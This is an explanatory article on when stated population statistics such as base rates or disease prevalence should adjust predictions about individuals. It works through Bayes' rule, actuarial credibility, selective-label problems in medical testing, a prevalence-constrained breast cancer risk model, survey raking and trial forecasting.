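# Should stated population statistics override observed data in model predictions about people?

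## What it means for a population statistic to override data

Models that predict something about a person use both statistics about a population the person belongs to and records of that person. A doctor combines the frequency of a disease with a patient's test result. An insurer combines the claim rate of a class of drivers with one driver's history. When the two disagree, someone has to decide how far the prediction should move toward the population figure. Statisticians and actuaries have worked out formal answers for the simple cases, psychologists have studied how people handle those cases, and lawyers and philosophers have argued about whether people may always act on the formal answer.

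For example, a car insurer's rate table might list an average of 0.10 claims a year for a group of drivers, while one driver in the group has made three claims in the past ten years, or 0.30 a year. The insurer has to forecast this driver's claims for next year, and the forecast would be three times as high if it used the driver's record instead of the group average.

The 0.10 is a stated statistic, which is a population figure that someone gives to the model or its builder and that the builder did not compute from the data at hand. The observed data are the records the model learns from or receives when it makes a prediction, including whatever the builder knows about the person. The part about the particular person, here the ten years of claims, is the individual evidence. A base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome in question. If 9% of the drivers in a group make at least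 one claim in a given year, the base rate of claiming is 9%. Many stated statistics are base rates, but an average, a total or a ratio between two groups can also be a stated statistic. A figure counts as stated because of how it reached the model, regardless of its quality, so a census result and a user's guess in a prompt both qualify.

### Three meanings of "override"

People use the word "override" for at least three operations, and an objection to one of them may leave the others untouched.

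The bluntest way to override data with a population statistic is to ignore the person's own record. An insurer does this if it bases every driver's premium on the group average of 0.10 claims a year. A driver who has made three claims then gets the same prediction as everyone else in the group.

An analyst can also keep the individual evidence and shift all the predictions together so that their average matches a stated population rate. Suppose a model gives three people probabilities of 5%, 10% and 30%, an average of 15%, but the published rate is 10%. The analyst converts each probability to odds (the chance that the outcome happens divided by the chance that it does not), multiplies all the odds by about 0.6, and converts them back. The predictions become roughly 3%, 6% and 21%, which average 10% and keep the three people in the same order.

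*LAVA* (2025) describes a related technique for verbal autopsy, which assigns causes of death from interviews. The language model GPT-5 names up to five likely causes for each death. The researchers give these causes set weights by rank and spread the remaining probability over all other causes in proportion to how common each was in the training data. They do this to improve population-level results, such as the share of deaths due to each cause. The training-data frequencies are not strictly a stated statistic, because they come from the system's own records, but figures from a national register could replace them without changing the procedure.

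The remaining operation replaces a relationship that the model learned from data with one that somebody asserts. Suppose the insurer's records show that drivers over seventy claim no more often than drivers of fifty, but a published table gives the older group 20% more claims, and the builder fixes the ratio in the model at 1.2. This changes the older drivers' predicted claims relative to the younger drivers', which a uniform shift would not do, though the overall average can stay the same. The builder may have good reason to do this, since the insurer may cover few people over seventy, and those few may be unusually careful. The drawback is that new records can no longer correct the ratio.

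### Bayes' rule and the taxi problem

Probability theory has a standard rule for combining a base rate with individual evidence. The prior is the probability one holds before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability one holds afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them most simply in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing this evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false.

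The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised the best-known illustration in 1972. *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) describes a cab involved in a hit-and-run accident at night, in a city where 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness identified the cab as Blue. When the court tested him under the same conditions, he named each colour correctly 80% of the time. Multiplying the prior odds that the cab was Blue, 15/85, by the likelihood ratio, 80/20, gives odds of 12/17, which is a probability of 12/29, or 41%.

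Out of a hundred cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 Blue ones Blue and wrongly call 17 of the 85 Green ones Blue. He would therefore say "Blue" 29 times and be right 12 times. His testimony is good evidence, since it raises the probability that the cab was Blue from 15% to 41%. The probability stays below one half because Green cabs are so common that even a fairly reliable witness mistakes more of them for Blue than there are Blue cabs.

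The median and most common answer is typically 80%, which is the witness's reliability. People do use the base rate when they have nothing else to go on. When the researchers left out the witness, almost everyone answered 15%. Psychologists call the failure to give the base rate enough weight base rate neglect. Tversky and Kahneman apply the term when people ignore the base rate or grossly underweight it, and *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* (Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues, 2022) describes it as an underweighting of prior information. Training does not reliably prevent it. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman recount, 60 students and doctors at Harvard Medical School estimated the chance that a person who tested positive for a disease had it, given a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and a false positive rate of 5%. Almost half answered 95%, and eleven gave the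 right answer, about 2%.

Researchers still dispute how general the error is. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, notes that Jonathan Koehler contested its universality in 1996, and that later researchers have tested it well beyond the rare outcomes used in most demonstrations. The wording of a problem also matters a good deal. Tversky and Kahneman tried a version in which the two companies were equal in size but Green cabs had 85% of the accidents. The median answer fell to 60%, although the correct one is still 41%. Their explanation is that people use a base rate that suggests a cause, such as reckless drivers at the Green company, but discard one that seems purely numerical. Bayes' rule treats both kinds the same way, so a model builder who finds one statistic compelling and another irrelevant should check whether the figures themselves differ or only the story that comes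 with them.

A base rate applies to a person only if that person comes from the population it describes. Tversky and Kahneman discuss an experiment by Icek Ajzen in which respondents judged whether a particular student had passed an exam. Some read that about 75% of the class had passed (or failed). Others read that an interviewer had deliberately picked a sample in which about 75% had passed (or failed). Raising the stated pass rate from about 25% to about 75% increased the judged probability of a pass by 0.34 in the first group and by only 0.12 in the second. Tversky and Kahneman think the effects should have been roughly equal. That seems right if the student was in the interviewer's sample. If the student could have been anyone who took the course, the pass rate in a hand-picked sample is no guide to whether the student passed, and respondents had good reason to discount it.

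Clinicians use the same arithmetic. *Validation of a screening score model to predict the development of retinopathy* applies it to retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of babies born early. In the study, 68 of 163 babies had the disease, which gives a prior of 0.42. A positive screen, with a likelihood ratio of 4.4, raises the probability to 0.76, and a negative one, with a ratio of 0.2, lowers it to 0.13. A hospital where only one such baby in ten develops the disease would have to start from its own prior of 0.10, and a positive screen would then give about 0.33, provided the score works equally well there.

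### Credibility: how much a person's record is worth

The taxi problem has a yes-or-no answer and a single piece of evidence. The driver's case is different, since the insurer wants a rate and the evidence builds up year by year. Actuaries handle it with a weighted average:

estimate = Z × own average + (1 − Z) × group average, with Z = n / (n + k)

Z is the credibility weight, the share of the estimate that comes from the person's own record. n is the number of years on record, and k is a constant that sets how quickly the record gains weight. If k is 10 and the driver has 10 years on record, Z is 10/20, and the estimate is 0.20 claims a year, halfway between the driver's own rate of 0.30 and the population rate of 0.10. If the insurer had seen the same driver rate over only 5 years, Z would be 5/15 and the estimate 0.17. Over 30 years, Z would be 30/40 and the estimate 0.25.

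Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, a chapter for trainee actuaries, explain why the best answer usually falls between the population statistic and the observed data. Accidents are partly random, so good drivers have some and bad drivers can go for years without one. A driver with a poor record is probably worse than average, but has probably also been unlucky, and that bad luck will not carry over into next year.

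The constant k measures the variation due to luck relative to the variation due to real differences between drivers. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter of an open actuarial textbook, defines it as the variance of a single driver's yearly claims around that driver's own long-run rate, averaged over all drivers, divided by the variance of those long-run rates across drivers. Over n years, luck contributes n times its one-year variance to the variance of total claims, while real differences contribute n² times theirs, because a bad driver is bad every year. Z is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences, which simplifies to n/(n + k).

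So k is larger when individual records are noisier or the members of the group are more alike. If drivers' claims follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, the variance of each driver's yearly claims equals that driver's mean, and the average variance is 0.10. A k of 10 then implies that true rates vary between drivers with a standard deviation of 0.10, which is a wide spread around a mean of the same size. If the standard deviation were only 0.05, k would be 40, the same ten-year record would get a weight of 20%, and the estimate would drop to 0.14. Insurers can measure these quantities. Bailey and Simon, in *An Actuarial Note on the Credibility of Experience*, used records from virtually every insurance company in Canada to work out how much weight to give the history of one private car.

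More intuitively, k is the number of years of driving that the group average counts as. If k is 10, the group average counts as ten imaginary years with one claim. The driver's own record adds ten real years with three claims, making four claims in twenty years, or 0.20 per year. Bayes' rule gives exactly this answer when claims follow a Poisson distribution and drivers' true rates follow a gamma distribution (a flexible family of skewed curves).

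In other settings the formula is only the best straight-line approximation to Bayes' rule, and it can go wrong when a single observation is decisive. Mahler and Dean use a bag of 60 four-sided, 30 six-sided and 10 eight-sided dice. Someone picks a die, rolls it once and asks for a forecast of its next roll. The average over the whole bag is 3, and the two variances are 2.15 and 0.45, so one roll gets a weight of about 17%. If the roll is an 8, the credibility estimate is about 3.9. But only an eight-sided die can show an 8, so the make-up of the bag no longer matters and the right forecast is 4.5, the average of such a die.

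Evidence about people is rarely that clean. The group average is stable but doesn't reflect differences among the members, while the person's record reflects those differences but is noisy. The formula above gives the group average full weight only when there is no record or all members are alike, and it never quite gives the record full weight. An older actuarial method does, and one common standard for it requires 1,082 claims. A whole trade, such as carpenters who need workers' compensation cover, may have that many, but the driver with 0.30 claims a year would need about 3,600 years to reach it.

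### Counting a base rate twice

Both formulas assume that the population figure and the individual evidence are separate, so that each is counted once. This is easy to get wrong with a trained model. If 15% of the cases in a classifier's training records were positive, its output already reflects that 15% and is therefore a posterior. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) makes the general point that a classifier's probabilities depend on how common each class was in its training data or, if the builder reweighted the classes during training, on the weights.

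Suppose a model trained on the taxi city's accident files gives a 41% probability that a cab the witness called Blue was in fact Blue. That figure already accounts for only 15% of cabs being Blue. A user who has read about base rate neglect then adjusts for the 15% again, multiplying the odds of 12/17 by 15/85, and gets 11%, which is far too low.

A model's predictions do need adjusting when it moves to a population with a different base rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives a formula that multiplies each class's probability by its new base rate, divides by its old one, and rescales the results to sum to one. If the taxi model moves to a city where half the cabs are Blue, dividing its odds of 12/17 by the old prior odds of 15/85 removes the old base rate and leaves 4, the likelihood ratio of the witness alone. The new prior odds are even, so the odds stay at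 4, a probability of 80%, which is the popular but wrong answer to the original taxi problem. The method assumes that the evidence behaves the same way in both places, as it would if the witness's eyesight were equally good in each.

A builder can also err by correcting for overlap that does not exist. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested language models on sets of reports that may come from one source. The models were told to count each source once, and their answers were compared with the exact posterior. When reports from the same source were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 test cases, and their answers were less accurate than without it. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate when they were pure copies. The experiment did not involve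 base rates, but the same caution applies to them. Before adding a stated statistic or dividing one out, the builder has to know what the model's training data already contained, which is often hard to find out for a large language model.

### What is usual and what is recommended

Another mistake is reading a rule as a frequency. A descriptive norm is what people usually do, while a prescriptive norm is what others think they should do. Ordinary language often uses the same wording for both. "Patients take these tablets for six months" might be a finding from pharmacy records or an instruction on a leaflet.

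Mistaking a recommendation for a description of behaviour can make a forecast badly wrong. Suppose a clinic wants to predict which patients will finish the course, and the builder treats the leaflet as a statement about behaviour. The model will start from a base rate near 100%. If 60% of patients actually finish, nearly all its predictions will be too high, and the patients who most need a reminder will not get one. A recommendation helps predict behaviour only through the rate at which people follow it, which somebody has to measure separately. The opposite mistake is to treat behaviour as a recommendation. If most patients stop after four months, a model should use that figure to forecast behaviour, but not to tell patients how long treatment should last.

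### Accuracy and moral permission

The discussion above is only about accuracy, meaning which combination of population statistic and observed data comes closest to the truth. It can still be wrong to use a statistic that makes a prediction more accurate.

Researchers who study representation often have to guess people's race from their names. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, compared tools for this on voters in North Carolina, where the voter file records the race that each person reported. A method that used only national surname tables was right for 63.5% of voters. Adding the racial make-up of the voter's county raised this to 70.7%, and using the census tract, a much smaller area, raised it to 74.1%. A political scientist can use such guesses to find out whether a group is missing from public life, and a landlord could use the same guesses to turn applicants away,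 so the gain in accuracy does not distinguish the two uses.

A method can be accurate for individuals but inaccurate for groups. When Pipal and colleagues treated each voter's most likely category as the true one, every tool underestimated the gap between White and Black voters in Democratic registration, by 36% to 65%.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen posed the moral question as a legal case. Suppose a rodeo has sold 499 tickets, but 1,000 people are in the stands. The organiser picks one of them at random and sues him for the price of admission. The probability that he did not pay is 50.1%, which meets the normal civil standard of proof, the balance of probabilities. Yet it seems unjust to make him pay when no evidence bears on him in particular, even if everyone accepts that 501 of the 1,000 did not pay.

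People show similar reluctance in surveys. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked people to evaluate someone's judgment in scenarios about a firefighter, a butcher and a construction worker, and only about 36 to 42% endorsed the Bayesian judgment, which takes the base rate into account. Some of the others may have made the taxi mistake. But a person who understands the arithmetic can still object, however precise the statistic, because she thinks people should answer only for what they themselves have done, or because the resulting errors would fall more heavily on one group than on another.

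## Breast cancer risk estimated with a known prevalence

The case for using a stated statistic to correct a model is strongest when the builder knows that the observed data leave out part of the population. This often happens in medical testing, because a hospital has results only for the patients doctors chose to test, and doctors tend to choose patients who seem likely to be ill. A model trained on those results is based only on tested patients, but the hospital wants to use it on everyone, partly to decide whom to test next.

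Computer scientists call such outcomes selective labels, a term that Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues coined in 2017. Their paper, *The Selective Labels Problem*, gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases him. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the problem at a company that made small loans. He could check whether the borrower repaid when a loan officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, but not when the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, because that loan was never made.

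In *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023) proposed a remedy that uses a published disease rate and tested it on breast cancer. Their data came from UK Biobank, a research database of about 500,000 British volunteers. They studied 54,746 women over the ten years before each woman joined, all aged 45 or younger at the start of that period. During those years, 51% of the women had a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and 3% of those who had one were diagnosed with breast cancer.

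### What the stated figure adds

The tested women with a diagnosis make up 0.51 × 0.03, or about 1.5%, of the whole group. Their results put no limit on the rate among the other 49%. The rate for the whole group would be 1.5% if none of the untested women had cancer and 50.5% if all of them did. The second figure is clearly implausible, but only information from outside the test results can rule it out. *Hidden Tails* (2026) addresses the general problem, in which selective observation leaves a range of population risks that all fit the available outcomes.

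Balachandar and colleagues closed the range with a stated prevalence, which is the base rate of a disease. They took a figure of 2% from the statistics of the charity Cancer Research UK. If u is the rate among untested women, then

0.51 × 0.03 + 0.49 × u = 0.02

which gives u = (0.02 − 0.0153) / 0.49, or about 1%. On these figures an untested woman was on average about a third as likely to have cancer as a tested one.

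### The model

That 1% is only an average, and the researchers wanted a risk for each woman. Their model has three equations:

risk score: r = b·x + z

chance of cancer = S(r)

chance of a test = S(a·r + d·x)

Here x stands for the woman's recorded features: her genetic risk score, any previous biopsy, her age at first period, her height, her race, her age group and how deprived her area is. The model estimates the weights b, which set how much each feature adds to her risk. The term z covers unrecorded factors that affect both her risk and the decision to test her, such as pain she described to her doctor. The logistic function S(r) = 1/(1 + e^−r) turns any score r into a probability.

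The third equation describes the decision to test. The number a sets how steeply the chance of a test rises with risk. The weights d account for other influences, such as poor access to a clinic or a screening policy based on age. Because z affects both risk and testing, a tested woman can have a higher risk than an untested woman with identical records. An ordinary model trained on the tested women cannot account for this difference.

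Fitting the model means finding parameter values that make the observed pattern of tests and diagnoses probable, after averaging over the possible values of z for each woman. Very different parameter values can fit almost equally well. The untested women may have had low risk, and doctors were right not to test them, or they may have had high risk and gone untested for other reasons. Balachandar and colleagues add two constraints to choose between these explanations.

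Under the prevalence constraint, the predicted chances of cancer for all the women, tested and untested, have to average about 2%. The fitting procedure applies a penalty that grows with the square of any gap from that figure. The expertise constraint rests on the assumption that doctors and patients mostly allocate tests by risk, so that some features affect testing only through risk. The researchers set d to zero for those features. If taller women have more tests, the model can fit this only by estimating a higher risk of cancer for them, so testing decisions also provide information about women who have no test result. The researchers did not apply this constraint to age, race, deprivation or genetic risk, because British screening policy depends on age, access to care is unequal, and doctors may not know a patient's genetic risk.

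The researchers also proved that fixing one parameter of a model at its true value cannot, on average, make the other parameters less certain, and makes them more certain whenever their best estimates depend on the fixed one. In simulations with 200 artificial datasets, each constraint gave narrower ranges for the parameters and, with one exception, estimates closer to the truth. A known prevalence can help geneticists in a similar way. *Retrospective score tests versus prospective score tests for genetic association* (2025) found that, in simulations of studies that recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people, a test had more power to detect a genetic association when it used the true prevalence. But the proof assumes that the fixed value is correct. A wrong prevalence can also narrow the ranges, which would make the model's builder more confident in a worse answer.

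### The false age trend

Without the prevalence constraint, the model's estimate of cancer risk rose with age and then fell, which contradicts what epidemiologists know about the disease. The tested women showed the same pattern. The National Health Service invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years, so a woman who has one earlier usually has a particular reason. The younger tested women were therefore at much higher risk than untested women of the same age.

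A made-up example shows how one overall rate can correct a trend by age. Suppose 10 of 1,000 women in their thirties develop cancer, as do 20 of 1,000 women in their late forties. Doctors test only 200 of the younger women, mostly those with symptoms, and find 8 of the 10 cancers. They test 900 of the older women, who are routinely invited, and find 19 of the 20 cancers. The rate among tested women is 4% for the younger group and 2.1% for the older, so a model trained on them would wrongly predict that risk falls with age. Applied to all 2,000 women, it would predict about 61 cancers.

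Now suppose the builder learns that the rate for all 2,000 women is 1.5%, or 30 cancers. The tests found 27, so only 3 of the 900 untested women can have cancer. Even if she spreads those 3 evenly over the untested women, her estimates become about 1.1% for the younger women and 1.9% for the older, close to the true 1% and 2%. The correction mainly changes the estimate for younger women because most of the untested women are young.

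A common alternative is to give extra weight to tested people who resemble the untested. Balachandar and colleagues tried this, and the false trend remained. In the made-up example, it would mean using the 200 tested women in their thirties to represent the 800 untested ones, which repeats the original mistake.

### How well the model ranked women

The stated 2% constrains the average prediction across women, which changes what the model infers about features such as age. Each woman's own features still determine how far her estimate is above or below that average.

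The estimates varied considerably between women, and those with higher estimates were more likely to have a cancer diagnosis. Among tested women whose results the researchers had held back from the fitting, 6.0% of those in the highest fifth of predicted risk had a diagnosis, against 1.8% in the lowest fifth. The untested women were harder to check, but some returned for a later Biobank visit, and by then 4.1% of the highest fifth had received a diagnosis, against 1.6% of the lowest. This is good evidence that the ranking also holds for untested women, although women who return may differ from those who don't.

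The researchers also withheld each woman's family history of breast cancer from the model and checked whether its estimate of z correlated with it. Among the fifth of women with the highest estimates, 15.6% had a mother or sister with the disease, compared with 7.5% in the lowest fifth.

The ranking is still far from precise. The model's AUC was 0.63, about the same as established breast cancer calculators that use similar information. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen woman with cancer than to one without, so guessing scores 0.5. A simpler model that counted every untested woman as healthy scored 0.60. Its age trend was also plausible, and among the untested women who came back, the cancer rate in its highest-risk fifth was 2.5 times the rate in its lowest, the same ratio as for the first model. So most of the benefit came from recognising that the untested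 women had a low cancer rate, and the exact rate mattered less for the ranking.

### Whether the national figure fits the volunteers

The taxi problem assumed that the court knew the base rate for the city the cab came from, but the women in Biobank may not match the population that the 2% describes. Only 5.5% of the people Biobank invited joined, and *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* found that 4.4% of participants reported poor health, compared with 9.3% of the eligible population.

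Li, Dite and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer incidence inconsistency between UK Biobank participants and the population*, followed 466,163 participants for a median of 12 years after they joined and found 10% fewer cancers overall than expected from national rates. Women who joined before the age of 45, however, had 1.13 times the national rate of breast cancer, possibly because they went for more screening, while older women had less than the national rate. Neither ratio applies directly to the women Balachandar and colleagues studied, because they came from both age groups and the ten years studied were before they joined. A woman who died of breast cancer during those ten years could not have joined.

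The rate among untested women depends on the gap between 2% and 1.5%, so a small error in the stated 2% can change it substantially. If the true figure for these women were 13% higher, at about 2.3%, the untested rate would be 1.5% instead of 1%. The *Breast Cancer* page of a British screening website, which uses figures from around 2005, gives the risk of developing the disease as 1 in 200 by age 40 and 1 in 50 by age 50. This implies a risk of about 1.5% over the ten years for a woman who was 40 at the start. If 1.5% were right for the whole group, the tested women would account for all the cancers and the untested rate would be roughly zero.

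Only 0.05% of the untested women had a diagnosis, so nearly all of the 1% would have to be cancers that were undetected when the women joined. National incidence figures, however, count diagnosed cancers. The group's 1.5% may be below 2% because cancers went undetected, because the volunteers had fewer cancers, or because 2% was too high for women of their ages. The calculation counts the whole gap as undetected cancer.

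Balachandar and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the assumed prevalence by lowering and raising the rate among untested women by 50%, which moved the overall prevalence to about 1.8% and 2.2%. The estimated effects of the features stayed similar, the age trend held, and the three versions gave closely related risks for each woman. An error of that size should therefore have little effect on how the women are ranked, but it changes the level of risk considerably, since the average risk of an untested woman is three times as high in the highest version as in the lowest. A doctor could rely on the model more for deciding which women to test first than for telling a woman her chance of cancer.

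The researchers concede that a "wildly misspecified" prevalence, such as assuming no cancer among the untested, could produce incorrect results. They suggest treating the figure as approximate when nobody knows it exactly. Sadhuka, Lin and colleagues (2025) did something similar with 425,087 emergency department visits in *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring*, which Pierson co-wrote. The records showed whether patients had died only for those admitted to a ward or to intensive care. Knowing that about 1% of patients die, they gave the model a prior centred on a risk of about 0.7% for a typical patient, with 0.2% to 1.8% falling within one standard deviation. The recorded admissions and deaths could then move the estimate. Where they could check the model's probabilities, these were much closer to the actual rates than those of simpler models.

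A looser constraint helps only if its range includes the true rate, and selective testing can bias published rates too. *A Counterfactual Framework for Estimating Infectious Disease Prevalence under Repeated Testing* (2026) warns that prevalence estimates are biased when some groups systematically go untested. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compared diagnosis records with laboratory measurements and found that the records missed many people whose results were already in the disease range. For anaemia, the chance of a recorded diagnosis also varied with deprivation and ethnicity in ways that severity did not explain. A prevalence figure compiled from such records would be too low, and more so for some groups than others. Before using a stated rate to fill a gap in the data, a model builder should find out whether it comes from a survey that tested people regardless of symptoms or from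 the same kind of records as the model's data.

### When the ranking itself is backwards

Selective testing can do more damage than a false age trend. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on electrocardiograms from patients who had all had a catheter test of their arteries. Among these patients, the models predicted who would go on to have a stent or bypass operation with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.77. When the researchers used the same scores to predict deaths and other serious heart events within 30 days among untested patients, the AUC fell to between 0.38 and 0.48, which is worse than guessing.

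They explain that some heart disease does not show on an electrocardiogram. A patient with a normal trace has the catheter test only if something else worries the doctor, such as severe symptoms or a blood result, and such patients often do have heart disease. A normal trace can therefore go with high risk in tested patients, even though it usually means that nothing is wrong in untested ones. A model trained to detect unstable angina, which often leaves the trace normal, had an AUC of only 0.31 on untested patients. Models trained on types of heart attack scored between 0.68 and 0.71.

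Schubert and colleagues did not try a prevalence constraint. Simply shifting every prediction until the average matched a known rate would not have helped, because the patients would have stayed in the same wrong order. The breast cancer model could use an overall rate to correct a trend because it also described how women came to be tested. In simulations, Schubert and colleagues found that reweighting the tested patients using only the model's inputs did not prevent the reversal. Reweighting by the true chance of a test, including reasons missing from the inputs, did prevent it, but hospitals rarely know that chance. They advise training a model on forms of disease that its inputs can reveal, or adding the symptoms and blood results that led doctors to order the test. They expect the same difficulty with mammograms, since some invasive lobular cancers do not show on the image and doctors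 find them by other means.

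## Patient forecasts and simulated people fitted to published totals

The correction that moved the taxi model to a new city and the shift that made three people's predictions average 10% are easy to confuse because each multiplies everyone's odds by a single number. But they use different methods to calculate that number and can give noticeably different predictions.

### Changing the base rate and matching the average

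Written in odds, the base-rate correction from the taxi example is:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

Suppose a hospital trains a model on surgical patients, half of whom had a complication. A second hospital, where the complication rate is 30%, wants to use the model. The base-rate odds are 1 in the training data and 0.3/0.7 at the second hospital, so the multiplier for each patient's odds is 0.43. A patient with a score of 0.8 has odds of 4. The adjustment lowers the odds to 1.71, which is a probability of 0.63.

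Mean matching, the shift to a stated average, finds the multiplier that brings a particular group's average score to the stated value. No simple formula gives the multiplier, but the average rises steadily with it, so a computer can find it by trial and error. For example, if four patients have scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.5, and the stated average is 0.3, the multiplier is about 0.35.

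| Original score | Base-rate correction (odds × 0.43) | Mean matching (odds × 0.35) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Average: 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The base-rate correction gives these four patients an average of 0.34, which is correct because a set with one patient from each score group is riskier than the second hospital's usual mix. If the first hospital has 400 patients, 100 with each score, and the scores are accurate, then 200 of them have a complication, including 80 of the 100 who score 0.8. The correction assumes that patients with complications look the same at both hospitals, and that patients without them do too. Among 400 patients at the second hospital, only 120 have a complication, so in every score group the number with a complication shrinks by a factor of 0.6 and the number without one grows by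 a factor of 1.4. The top group now has 76 patients, 48 with a complication and 28 without, and the other groups have 92, 108 and 124. The corrected probability for the top group is 48/76, or 0.63, and the average over all 400 patients is exactly 0.30.

Mean matching treats the 30% as a fact about the people on the list. A hospital might know, for example, that 30% of last month's patients had a complication but not which ones. The method goes wrong if the figure describes a wider population. Dropping the two low-scoring patients and matching the other two to 0.3 would lower the forecast for the patient who scored 0.8 from 0.58 to 0.40, although nothing about him had changed. The base-rate correction gives him 0.63 regardless of who else is on the list.

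### The smallest change that fits

Other adjustments can bring the four patients' average to 0.3. Subtracting 0.2 from every score works, but it gives the last patient a probability of zero, which would mean a complication is impossible. Multiplying every score by 0.6 also works, though scaling can push probabilities above 1 when the stated average is higher than the model's.

Statisticians often choose the predictions that meet the stated figure while departing as little as possible from the originals. They commonly measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each possible outcome, this takes the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, and then averages these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights:

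divergence = sum over outcomes of q × log(q/p)

Here p is the old probability of an outcome and q the new one. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows quickly when the new predictions give high probability to outcomes that the old ones made unlikely. Summed over the four patients, it is 0.50 for subtracting 0.2, 0.45 for multiplying the scores by 0.6, and 0.41 for multiplying the odds by 0.35. The last is the lowest total possible for predictions that average 0.3. At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one patient to another cannot reduce the total, and that is true only when everyone's log odds have moved by the same amount.

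The same principle works for outcomes with many possible values, such as survival times, and for several stated figures at once. The solution has a form called an exponential tilt:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(λ₁f₁(y) + λ₂f₂(y) + …)

Each f is a quantity with a stated average, and the fitting procedure sets each λ so that the fitted average matches the stated one. For a complication, f is 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise, so the tilt multiplies its odds by exp(λ), and a λ of −1.05 gives the multiplier of 0.35. A median survival of 15 months fits the same form. In that case, f is 1 for anyone who dies within 15 months and 0 for everyone else, and its average must be one half.

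Predictions must meet a hard constraint exactly, whereas missing a soft constraint, like the breast cancer model's 2% prevalence, only adds a penalty. For the four patients, suppose the procedure minimises the average divergence per patient plus half of ρ times the squared gap between the average prediction and the stated 0.3, where ρ is the strength of the penalty. The average prediction then moves from 0.5 to 0.37 with ρ at 10, and to 0.31 with ρ at 100. A builder can choose a large ρ for a precise figure and a small one for a rough estimate.

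### Raking a survey to known totals

Survey researchers have used this kind of adjustment, called raking, since 1940. They often know the total for each category in a population, such as how many people are young and how many have jobs, but not how many young people have jobs. Suppose a survey of 100 people gives the first column below, while the census shows that 40% of the population is young and 50% is employed.

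| | Survey | After raking |
|---|---|---|
| Young, employed | 30 | 30 |
| Young, not employed | 20 | 10 |
| Old, employed | 10 | 20 |
| Old, not employed | 40 | 40 |

The procedure first scales the two age groups, multiplying the young by 40/50 and the old by 60/50. This corrects the age totals but leaves only 36 people employed, so it next scales the employed up to 50 and the others down to 50. That changes the age totals slightly, so the procedure keeps alternating until both the age and employment totals match.

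Si and Zhou (2019) explain in *Bayes-raking* that, of all tables with the right totals, the raked table diverges least from the survey table, and that it preserves the survey's associations. In this example, the odds of having a job are six times as high for the young as for the old, both before and after raking. The census totals don't determine that ratio, because any number of young employed people from 0 to 40 would fit them. The choice of 30 comes entirely from the survey.

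In a small survey, the association may be largely due to chance. Raking also fails to converge if the totals are inconsistent, for instance when they come from different sources, and it cannot fill a cell that is empty in the survey, since zero times anything is zero. Si and Zhou address these problems by treating the totals as approximate, another soft constraint, and by giving empty cells a small positive starting value. In their simulations, this method did about as well as ordinary raking with large samples and better with sparse tables.

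### Forecasting a cancer trial from older ones

Companies planning a drug trial need to know how patients on the existing treatment are likely to fare. Published results from earlier trials usually include only averages and survival curves, often for patients who differ from those the company wants to enrol. *FRESH* (Fuller, Bertolini and colleagues, 2026) fits a generative model to such results. The model simulates patients one at a time, first drawing each patient's characteristics and then an outcome given those characteristics. The researchers work for Unlearn.AI, which sells such models to drug developers, so they have a commercial interest in the method.

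In FRESH, the researchers first discard simulated patients who would not have qualified for the trial and reweight the rest to match its published table of patient characteristics, such as age, sex and general fitness. They then keep those patients and weights fixed and tilt the patients' outcomes to match the published survival figures. To do this, the computer repeatedly draws a new survival time for a patient from the original model and accepts or rejects it with a probability that depends on the tilt. After each round, it adjusts the values of λ to bring the simulated totals closer to the published ones.

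If the procedure fitted characteristics and outcomes together, it could match a high survival figure partly by choosing healthier patients, as long as their characteristics still matched the published ones. Fixing the patients first prevents this. It also means that two trials with the same entry criteria and published characteristics get the same simulated patients.

Fuller and colleagues tested FRESH on BREAKWATER, a trial of a new drug combination for people with advanced bowel cancer and a mutation called BRAF V600E. Patients with this mutation tend to die sooner than others with the disease. The 243 patients in the control arm were assigned standard chemotherapy instead of the new drugs. The researchers tried to forecast how this group would do using data from two older trials, which had enrolled patients with and without the mutation between 2003 and 2011.

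The researchers simulated patients on each type of chemotherapy and fitted them to the results of the older trial that had used it. They kept only the simulated patients who had the mutation and met BREAKWATER's other entry criteria, and reweighted them to match the characteristics of the real control arm. They repeated this with five versions of the model and 100 resampled versions of the older results, which gave 500 forecasts.

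| | Published result (95% interval) | Forecast (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Median survival | 15.1 months (13.7–17.7) | 14.5 months (13.0–15.7) |
| Alive at 12 months | 66% (60–72%) | 60% (56–64%) |
| Alive at 24 months | 29% (22–36%) | 22% (18–26%) |
| Median time to progression or death | 7.1 months (6.8–8.5) | 7.7 months (7.3–8.2) |
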